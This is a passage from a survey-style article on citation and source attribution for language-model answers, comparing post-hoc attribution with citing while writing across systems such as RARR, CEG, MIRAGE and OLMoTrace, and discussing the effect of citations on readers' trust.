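Editing had mixed effects on usefulness. When PaLM extracted short answers from the edited texts, RARR's edits improved accuracy on Natural Questions by roughly 5%. Every editor tested lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, by up to 2.6%.

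### Where RARR's edits fail

Misleading evidence can make RARR replace a true claim with a false one. In one case, an answer correctly stated that the television drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search returned a page advertising the show on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV.

RARR can also correct a premise without changing the conclusion that depends on it. One answer reasoned that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand, so he needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged.

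RARR edits a claim only when it detects a disagreement with the evidence, so claims that have no evidence either way usually stay in the text. Some, such as obvious statements, need no source, but others are inventions that the system should remove. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a Qwen model that could use tools. The model corrected all 33 of its unsupported claims after seeing evidence against them, but changed none when the check returned no information.

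A system therefore needs a separate rule for claims without evidence. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system for writing fact-checking articles in which the editor has instructions to remove a sentence if no available evidence supports any version of it.

Small edits also don't suit answers that are wrong throughout. RARR raised the automatic attribution score only from 18.5 to 18.9 on PaLM's answers to ELI5 questions, many of which expressed opinions or rested on a false premise.

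### Regenerating the answer

Citation-Enhanced Generation, or CEG, writes the whole answer again instead of editing it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots*, describe the following loop:

1. The system splits the answer into sentences and searches Wikipedia for each one.
2. A language model acts as the NLI model and labels each sentence factual or nonfactual, using the retrieved documents.
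3. If any sentence is nonfactual, the system sends the original model the question, its old answer, the nonfactual sentences and the documents, and asks for a new answer.
4. The system checks the new answer in the same way. It stops when every sentence passes or when it reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

The stated aim is to keep regenerating until citations support every statement. But in the main regeneration test, the checking model is instructed to label a sentence nonfactual only if it contains an error, so an unsupported sentence can still pass.

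That test used 2,000 questions from HaluEval, a benchmark in which the model chooses between a correct answer and an invented one. ChatGPT scored 63.4% without help, 61.4% when it received documents beforehand, and 69.5% with CEG. It scored 68.6% when asked to reason step by step without documents, so CEG's advantage over this much simpler method could be chance. Because the model doesn't write its own answers, the test also gives little information about citation recall in longer texts.

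This kind of loop depends on the accuracy of its checker. In a separate test on human-labelled answers, CEG with GPT-4 flagged about 80 of 147 false segments and 56 of 385 true ones. About 41% of its flags were mistakes, and it missed about 46% of the false segments.

Repeated attempts do not remove this problem. As with wrong citations, the share of accepted sentences that are wrong depends on both the checker and how many new versions are wrong. At GPT-4's error rates, if half of the new versions are wrong and each attempt is independent, 35% of the accepted sentences would be wrong, however many attempts the system makes. Unlike simply asking the model to try again, giving it useful documents can make wrong versions rarer.

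### What newer systems achieve

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on closed-book answers. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against European clinical guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer up to three times if the check found contradictions. The experiment tested four search methods three times each, producing 1,920 final answers.

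The researchers examined all 606 claims that the verifier had flagged at the first check. Only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. The verifier had misjudged 235, and the rest matched a different source or a different version of the guidelines. Many of the flagged claims were repeats, so the next table counts each distinct claim once.

| Result after rewriting | False claims | Correct claims flagged by mistake |
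|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong by the rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs or search methods | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

Rewriting corrected 64% of the false claims but introduced errors into 20% of the correct ones, because the model had to fix claims that had nothing wrong with them.

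Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7% of the final answers, counting only errors that the verifier still flagged at the end. Rewriting had introduced 35% of those errors. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found that five were wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. That would be about 450 errors (plausible range about 95 to 960), or roughly one for every four answers. The 1.7% figure therefore greatly understates how many answers contained an error.

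In *FactCorrector*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) tested a system that considers all the evidence for and against each claim together before rewriting. They used answers to ELI5 questions. Reddit users wrote half of the answers, and a language model wrote the other half to contain errors. The share of supported claims rose from 78% to 97% with Llama 3.3 70B and from 62% to 84% with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

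These scores are probably inflated, because the same assessment software guided the rewriting and graded the results. In a human check of 30 answers, FactCorrector corrected 67% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 28% of the correct ones. It made little or no improvement to history answers that were already about 89% accurate.

### When does rewriting become retrieve-then-read?

Rewriting turns post-hoc attribution into retrieve-then-read when it puts the evidence in the model's prompt, sometimes for only part of an answer.

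RARR uses a snippet to correct the draft, but about 90% of the text in its factual answers is kept from the closed-book draft. Masimov and colleagues' system also stays close to post-hoc attribution, because its rewriting prompt contains only the flagged claims and a short reason for each flag, not the guideline passages. With CEG, an answer remains closed-book if it passes the first check, but otherwise becomes retrieve-then-read at the first regeneration, because the model rewrites the whole text with documents in its prompt.

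Even then, one difference remains, because the system has searched with a draft as well as, or instead of, the question. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, notes that a complete draft gives the search more information but also introduces more unsupported assumptions.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested how much checking the draft claim by claim helps. For one baseline, they instructed the model to rewrite answers using only passages retrieved for the question and to ignore its own knowledge, which is close to retrieve-then-read. With Llama 3.3 70B, 96% of the baseline's claims had support, compared with 97% for FactCorrector. With the other three models, the baseline was two to seven points behind.

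Checking each claim had a much clearer advantage when the original text was correct. On 100 true statements with conflicting evidence, the baseline preserved the meaning of 6% to 13%, depending on the model, while FactCorrector preserved 60% to 87%. Rewriting everything from passages can thus bring back a weakness of retrieve-then-read, in which misleading passages replace facts the model would have stated correctly without them.

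Rewriting from passages also removes the limit that the model's knowledge places on citation recall, while small edits remove only part of it. RARR can correct a magnitude that the draft got wrong, but its questions come from the draft, so they are unlikely to cover an important fact that the draft left out.

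## Does an attached source show where the answer came from?

In the closed-book pipeline, an attached source doesn't show where the answer came from. The system fetches the passage after the model has written the claim, so the retrieved copy can't have influenced the claim. The model may have learned the fact from the same article during training, but the citation isn't evidence of that. Edited claims are an exception, because the passage that prompts a correction does influence the new wording.

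### Support and cause

A reader can ask whether a source could support a claim, and also whether it caused the model to make the claim. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it influenced the output. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, require both. They call a citation of document *a* for statement *s* faithful if:

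1. *a* is one of the documents the model retrieved as context.
2. *a* supports *s*.
3. *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

Citation recall and precision test only whether a source supports the answer. A post-hoc source can do that, but the model did not use it to write the answer, so Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. They see these citations as rationalisations, because the model answers from memory and the citation makes the answer look researched. They consider this most dangerous in law and medicine, where the documents are complex and claims are hard to check against them.

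One reply is that a reader who wants to check a claim needs a source that supports it and doesn't need to know how the model produced it. The "Tsunami" passage is equally good evidence about the record wave whether or not the model read it. The AIS standard also doesn't require that the answer came from the source.

The reply is sound if the reader opens the passage and judges it, but weaker if the reader takes the citation as a sign that the model used the source to write the answer. Suppose a closed-book answer gives a drug dose and cites a guideline that supports it, but the guideline's next paragraph lists patients who should take less. A reader who assumes the model worked from the guideline may also assume that the answer would have included this exception.

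Which kind of link matters depends on the purpose. The table follows Worledge and colleagues' classification.

| Purpose | What the source must do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a fact | Support the claim | The source need not have been in the training data |
| Paying authors for their contribution | Influence the output | A page that merely agrees with the output contributed nothing |
| Confirming that a model no longer uses deleted personal data | Influence the output | The question is whether the data still has an effect |
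| Finding the training data behind a wrong answer | Both | Influential documents can be unrelated to the answer's meaning |
| Detecting memorised text | Both | The text must match a training document that also influenced the output |

Post-hoc attribution can therefore serve the first purpose but not the others by itself. Some users need both kinds of link. In one of Worledge and colleagues' examples, a lawyer drafting a rental contract with a language model wants sources showing that the contract follows local law, and also wants to know whether any clauses came from contracts written for another state.

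### Do citations written with the answer show its origin?

A model that cites passages as it writes can meet all three conditions, but its citations don't guarantee that it has. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations:

1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five passages.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, and added it to a different passage.
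3. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage.

An isolated phrase such as "Emperor penguin" does not support any claim, so a model that chooses citations by content should ignore it. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

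In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 7B and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

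With relevant but uncited passages, this happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia and for 3% on one based on web text. The control was most important for passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited these somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% figure is hard to interpret.

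Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built by training the same model to give correct answers. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one followed them slightly more often on one dataset.

These tests show that citations can follow matching words, but they are weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

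van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured the effect on the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence:

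score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the strength of the preference for citing in one run. The patched run uses the irrelevant document plus a signal copied from the run with the relevant document. A score of 1 means the copied signal fully restores the preference, and 0 means it has no effect.

Whether the model cited the document depended on many components. An important one early in the network was a match between names, such as "Uganda" appearing in both the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive signals. Strengthening the components that promoted citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the accuracy of the answers. This suggests that citing and answering are at least partly separate.

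Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so their experiment does not show that it ignored the document when answering. The irrelevant documents were also generally about other subjects, so matching names was enough to distinguish them from the relevant ones. A document about Uganda that omitted its capital would be a harder test. The study tested one small model, mostly with single-document prompts.

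### Measuring the influence of passages

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a two-step method meant to cite the passages that influenced an answer.

First, it finds the words that depended on the passages. For each token *yᵢ* in the answer, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the passages in the prompt:

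*mᵢ* = KL(probabilities with passages ‖ probabilities without passages)

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. MIRAGE selects tokens whose score is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average.

Second, it finds which words in the passages changed the model's choice of token. It compares the token the model wrote with the one the model would have preferred without the passages, and calculates how sensitive the choice between them is to each word in the prompt. It then cites the passages that contain the most influential words.

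On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human judgements of the passages 83.4% of the time without calibration. The NLI model TRUE, with machine translation into English, agreed 84.2% of the time. On ELI5, citation F1 for Zephyr 7B was 45.6 with MIRAGE and 30.6 when the model cited passages itself. For Llama 2 7B, the scores were closer, at 27.6 with MIRAGE and 26.0 with self-citation.

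But these scores measure whether a passage supports the answer, not whether the model used it. Human judges assessed support directly, and TRUE did so for the ELI5 citations. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, while a passage described using the code to stop an alarm that had already gone off. TRUE classified the passage as supporting the claim, but MIRAGE did not cite it. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE, and the passage does fail to support the claim. The model may still have taken the keypad detail from that passage and got the rest wrong, in which case MIRAGE missed a passage that influenced the answer.

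MIRAGE requires access to the model's internals, and its results depend on how it calculates influence. Qi and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. MIRAGE can also attribute an answer only to passages in the prompt. A closed-book answer is generated without any passages, so the two sets of probabilities are identical and every *mᵢ* is zero.

### Tracing answers to training text

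The origins of a closed-book answer lie in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It favours long stretches and rare words.
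3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by their relevance to the prompt and answer, using BM25.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because the software has sorted the training text in advance and can look up a match without scanning all of it. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool showed training documents with the same words.

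Such a match proves that the words were in the training data, which an ordinary post-hoc citation can't do. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as supporting evidence for it. The same words could appear in a document that later contradicts the claim, and the model could have learned the fact from documents that word it differently.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code in which variables and other items had been renamed. The paper reports that the tool did well on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did.

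A causal test would compare models trained with and without a document *d*:

influence of *d* = loss without *d* − loss with *d*

Loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability, so a positive result means that *d* made the answer more likely. Retraining a large model for every document is impractical. Researchers have developed approximations called influence functions, but Liu and colleagues think these require too much computation for trillions of tokens. Even an exact calculation might not identify a single source. If thousands of documents mention the Lituya Bay wave, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, even though the model learned the fact from them collectively.

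### Searching only for support

Even for a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is supported, a post-hoc citation can give a one-sided picture. A query that contains the model's claim tends to find pages that agree with it, and the linking rule then leaves out passages that contradict it. If nine pages give the height of the Lituya Bay wave as about 150 metres and one gives it as 524, the claim of 524 metres still gets a source, and the reader sees no sign of the disagreement.

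Worledge and colleagues suggest adding a check for sources that contradict a claim. A post-hoc system could search with a neutral question as well as the claim, use an NLI model that distinguishes contradiction from neutral, and show the strongest passages for and against the claim. For the magnitude of 6.8, the reader would see the passage that gives 7.8 instead of just a missing citation. This check needs its own threshold, because a system that examines many passages will sometimes mistake an irrelevant one for a contradiction.

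*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that one-sided explanations can make errors harder to notice. Participants judged answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had three paragraphs from it, and some had an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer. People with the three paragraphs worked faster than people with the full article and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them noticed fewer errors.

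The paragraph search covered only the article the answer was about, so unlike a search of a larger corpus, it could not return a different page that repeats the error.

### How do citations affect readers?

Citations can raise trust even when they are irrelevant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested a simple form of post-hoc attribution on 303 people, who asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. For some participants, software searched Google using the finished answer and attached the top result or the top five, without checking whether the results supported the answer. A second group got random links from earlier participants' questions, and a third group got none.

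People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though valid citations raised trust more than random ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations, by moving the mouse over them, for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Answers whose random citations they had checked scored 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Random citations seem to raise trust mainly when people don't check them. However, sceptical people may be more likely to check, so the experiment can't show that checking itself lowered trust.

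Other studies find that few readers check the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates of any chatbot tested. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a source cited in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, in 1% of visits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the 98,020 claims examined. Because people rarely click the links, few would discover these errors that way.

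Reading the sources doesn't always protect people either. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with answers and citations from CORA, a retrieve-then-read system. The physicians also judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the citations helped only when CORA was right:

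| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician already persuaded by a wrong answer may have been more inclined to see support for it. The pattern is still a concern for post-hoc systems, because they search specifically for passages that agree with the answer.

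Results from a chatbot for data analysis are more encouraging. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations made correct claims seem more accurate to readers and incorrect claims seem less accurate. Each citation opened a small window showing the steps and results behind the claim, which probably made errors easier to spot. But people who trust a model less may not rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they did not rely on its answers significantly less.

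## When is it better to attach sources afterwards?

The answer depends mostly on what the model read before writing and on whether anyone can still change the text. Recent papers use "post-hoc" for three different settings:

1. The model answers from memory, and software then searches a corpus for sources.
2. The model writes from passages, and a later step links its claims to those passages.
3. The text already exists, such as a published article, and needs references without any change to its wording.

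If attaching sources afterwards works well for answers written from supplied passages, that is only weak evidence that it will work for answers written without any (closed-book). In the first case, the supporting passage is probably among those the model was given.

### Comparing the two orders directly

In September 2025, Saxena and colleagues compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B for nearly every method. Their main results compare the most elaborate method of each kind, CoT Citation and CEG. In CoT Citation, the model reasons step by step over retrieved evidence and cites as it writes. CEG, the system that regenerates answers, adds citations and checks them after the answer is drafted.

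On ALCE, CEG reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, compared with 37% and 21% for CoT Citation. On FEVER, CoT Citation reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage, while CEG reached about 75% on both. "Correctness" here combines precision and recall, measured against a fixed list of correct citations.

The meaning of "coverage" is less clear. The paper defines it as the share of the listed citations that appear in the response, which is almost the same as its definition of recall. Yet CoT Citation's recall on FEVER was 88%, more than three times its coverage. The paper's main argument for citing afterwards is that it gives higher coverage, but CEG had higher recall than CoT Citation only on ALCE.

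The two headline methods differ in much more than when they cite. Saxena and colleagues also tested a simpler retrieval-based method in both orders, which makes a fairer comparison:

| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
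| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| FEVER | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

Citing afterwards gave higher coverage on all four datasets but higher correctness only on ALCE, by just two points. Most of CEG's 22-point lead in correctness on ALCE therefore seems to come from its particular method rather than from citing afterwards.

On ALCE, Llama scored 88% for correctness when it added citations afterwards with no retrieval, about twice CEG's score. The same approach scored 4% on LongBench-Cite and 3% on REASONS. Saxena and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a fault in the scoring seems a more likely reason for the high ALCE score than a real ability to cite from memory.

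The datasets also represent different settings. FEVER and REASONS supply fixed sentences that need references. The post-hoc methods attached a citation to each sentence, while the other methods had to repeat the sentence with a citation in it, a task few real users would ask for. On ALCE and LongBench-Cite, the post-hoc methods started from a draft without citations, but the paper does not specify whether the model had read the passages before drafting. None of the four comparisons is clearly a test of closed-book answers.

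Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, such as healthcare and law, and citing while writing where precision is critical. These categories overlap, since medicine needs precision at least as much as coverage: a wrong source for a drug dose can do more harm than a missing one. On FEVER, which the paper uses to represent checking claims in health and law, the simpler method was more precise when it cited while writing (78%) than when it cited afterwards (72%).

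The human evaluation partly supports the recommendation. Two annotators found that the cited evidence backed every claim in 78% of the post-hoc responses and 69% of the others. However, these averages pool all the methods, and some methods ran on only one or two of the datasets. The annotators also found citations that were invented or outside the reference collection in 37% of the post-hoc responses and 41% of the others. At these error rates, neither order would be safe for high-stakes use without a further check.

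### Matching an answer to a few documents

A June 2026 paper, *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, reports that Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, scored much better when sources were attached after it wrote its answer than when it was prompted to cite as it wrote. Software attached the sources by matching sentences in the answer to sentences in a few documents already selected for the question. All scores in the table are F1 scores out of 100.

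| Dataset | Candidate documents per question | Right document, answering first | Right text within the document, answering first | Right document, citing while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 1.61 | 93.74 | 75.07 | 18.16 |
| ExpertQA | 3.25 | 82.50 | 32.70 | 42.15 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 5.0 | 47.36 | 16.83 | 36.57 |

The score of 93.74 on ASQA is less impressive than it looks, because the questions had only 1.61 candidate documents on average. If every question had at least one, then at least 39% had exactly one, and the software could not choose the wrong document for those.

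The low score on BioASQ may also be misleading. If all five documents for a question counted as correct, a system that cited one of them would score 33 and a system that cited two would score 57. A score of 47.36 could therefore mean that the software cited too few documents rather than the wrong ones.

Finding the right document is also easier than finding evidence that supports the claim. In the Lituya Bay example, linking the false magnitude of 6.8 to the "Megatsunami" passage would count as a success on this measure, even though the passage contradicts the claim. A full post-hoc pipeline must also find its few candidates among millions of passages before it can choose between them. These results show that software can match a finished answer to documents from a short, relevant list, which is only the last part of the task.

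### When the model has read the sources

When a model writes from documents, whether it is better to attach sources during or after writing depends on how well the model can cite. Buchmann and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving five models a long document and a task, such as answering a question about a scientific paper. Either the models cited paragraphs as they wrote, or a retriever searched the same document for evidence after they had written their responses. The table shows the average quality of the evidence across six datasets.

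| Model | Citing while writing | Citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 48.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on the tasks | 68.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3 | 46.2 |
| Longchat 7B | 10.5 | 40.5 |

The large models and the trained model, Flan-T5-XL, did better when they cited as they wrote. The two small models without task training, Mistral and Longchat, did much better when a retriever added the sources afterwards. Training seems to matter more than size, because Flan-T5-XL is smaller than both Mistral and Longchat. Citing while writing did not noticeably reduce answer quality for the three models that were good at it.

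Summaries of government reports were an exception, as citing afterwards gave better evidence for all five models, although the gain for GPT-4 was only one point. Summaries tend to repeat the wording of the original, which makes the source easy for a retriever to find.

More recent models show a similar split. In Buchmann and Gurevych's test with linked facts, the best retriever found 70.4% of the needed documents. On the questions each model answered correctly, GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the needed documents as it wrote, but Llama 3.1 8B cited 54.3%. Saxena and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, so their comparison may favour citing afterwards more than a test with a stronger model would. The gap between models depends on how hard the task is, however. When one document was enough, almost every model with more than 3 billion parameters cited it over 95% of the time.

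A later step can also remove sources. In *MegaMem* (August 2026), which answers questions from a company's internal documents, this step cut the average source list from 5.00 documents to 2.31. This could not affect answer quality, because the system had already written the answer.

A shorter list is useful only if the right documents remain on it. Attribution after answering made *MegaMem*'s source lists shorter but hardly any more reliable. In a closely related test, the share of reported documents that were invalid fell only from 77.4% to 76.0%, so the step must have removed valid and invalid documents at almost the same rate. The list went from roughly 1.1 valid documents out of 5 to 0.6 out of 2.3. The previous leader on the same benchmark had an invalid share of 47.0%.

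### How accurate are the citations of research agents?

Research agents search the web many times and write a long report with citations. Because they read sources before writing, they avoid the main weakness of closed-book answers, but many of their citations still fail.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to agents built on 14 models. Software extracted each claim and its citation from the agents' reports and opened the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 77%, while GPT-5.4 scored 48% even though all its links worked.

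As the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models have difficulty combining information from so many sources. Alternatively, agents that search more may write more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

The scores may be too low for two reasons. The grading software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the agent may not have meant it to cover. It also judged each source separately, so a claim that needed two sources together could be marked as unsupported by each.

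Most of these scores are higher than the 9% to 38% found for closed-book answers in the 2022 and 2023 experiments, but the questions, models and graders all differed. The audit also did not test whether a second search after writing would have found better sources.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that question. They asked 14 models 222 questions, gave them sections from four clinical guidelines, and told them to support each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but didn't mention the 12th week.

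Zhang and colleagues then had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, search the same guideline sections for the missing evidence:

| Model that wrote the answer | Claims with full support from its own quotations | Claims with full support after a second search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.9% | 38.6% |

For Claude Opus 5, the search found full support for 316 of the roughly 350 claims that contained an unsupported detail. In most cases, the model had read the evidence but quoted too little of it. The gain was smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because the search covered only claims that already had a partly supportive quotation, and many of Haiku's had none.

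The figures after the second search may be somewhat too high, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash both judged the original quotations and looked for new evidence. Its judgements of the quotations closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 70. Some of the improvement is possible without a second search, since most models did better when prompted to quote support for every point in a claim.

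This is the strongest recent case for attaching sources afterwards, but it concerns answers written from retrieved passages. The search worked because the system had already retrieved the few sections that contained the evidence.

### Products that check an answer after writing it

Google's Gemini chatbot has offered a form of post-hoc checking to the public. In a 2024 version of its help pages, Google describes a "Double-check response" button that appeared below an answer. When a user pressed it, the software searched Google for content related to each statement and highlighted the results:

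| Highlight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | The search found content that was probably similar to the statement |
| Orange | The search found content that was probably different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to judge, or the statement was not meant to be factual |

According to the help page, the linked page was not necessarily one Gemini had used to write its answer, which is true of post-hoc citations in general. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page on how the product communicates its limits, lists the steps users saw during a check, including searching Google and evaluating the statements.

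The design limited what users could learn in two ways. Green meant that the content was similar, which is a weaker standard than entailment. Orange meant either disagreement or a lack of relevant results, and users had to open the link, if there was one, to find out which. Google still promoted the feature as "built-in fact checking".

It is unclear whether the feature is still available. By October 2026, the help page had become Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which describes a "Sources" button and doesn't mention double-checking. But *Gemini's Double-Check Response* (2026), a video tutorial from May, still shows how to find the option in a menu. According to the current help page, the links only "may include content that is related to parts of Gemini's response", so a user cannot assume a listed source supports a particular claim.

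Google has also made links more prominent in its search engine. *Only the facts* (Diaz, 2026) reports that an October update to Google's AI search answers was meant to help users check facts. More visible links may lead more people to open the sources, but they do not make the sources more likely to support the answer.

### Choosing an order

**Existing text.** Attaching sources afterwards is the only option when the wording can't change, as with published articles, archived answers and text from someone else's chatbot. A person usually needs to check the results. On REASONS, where the task is to find references for sentences from scientific papers, no method that Saxena and colleagues tested scored above 29% for correctness. The test counts other suitable papers as wrong, so the suggestions may be more useful than this score implies.

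When a question depends on private or recent facts, the system should retrieve documents before the model answers, because a later search can't add facts that the model never knew. *MegaMem* answered 86.5% of questions correctly from about 10 million tokens of company documents. Checking the citations after writing is still worthwhile.

Post-hoc attribution needs only the finished text, so it works with any model. Citing while writing requires control over the prompt and a model that cites well. A separate retriever may choose sources better than a small model that has not been trained to cite, even if the model has read the documents. Developers who can inspect a model's internals can also use its attention, meaning how strongly it drew on each document. Buchmann and Gurevych combined attention with the model's own citations and a retriever's scores, and got the best average results for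 all six models they tested. However, attention values are not available for most commercial models.

A closed-book system can show its answer immediately and add the sources later, but this may save little time. With collections of 60 to 100 million tokens, *MegaMem* took 2.5 to 3.3 seconds to answer, including 0.3 to 1.1 seconds to retrieve documents, so skipping the search would have saved about a second at most. Citing afterwards isn't consistently faster overall. On ALCE, CEG, which cites afterwards, took 6 seconds per question, while CoT Citation, which cites while writing, took 17. But the simpler retrieval method took 9 seconds when it cited afterwards and 6.5 when it cited while writing. Checking only when the user asks, as Gemini's button did, saves more time, but users may then never check an answer that looks convincing.

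For **public, well-established facts**, a closed-book draft is a reasonable choice if the model is accurate on the subject and declines to answer when its confidence is low. It is most attractive when searches based on the question tend to return misleading passages but the corpus states the individual facts clearly. If searches based on the question also work well, there is little reason not to give the model the passages before it writes. The system can still search again for any claim that its citations do not fully support.
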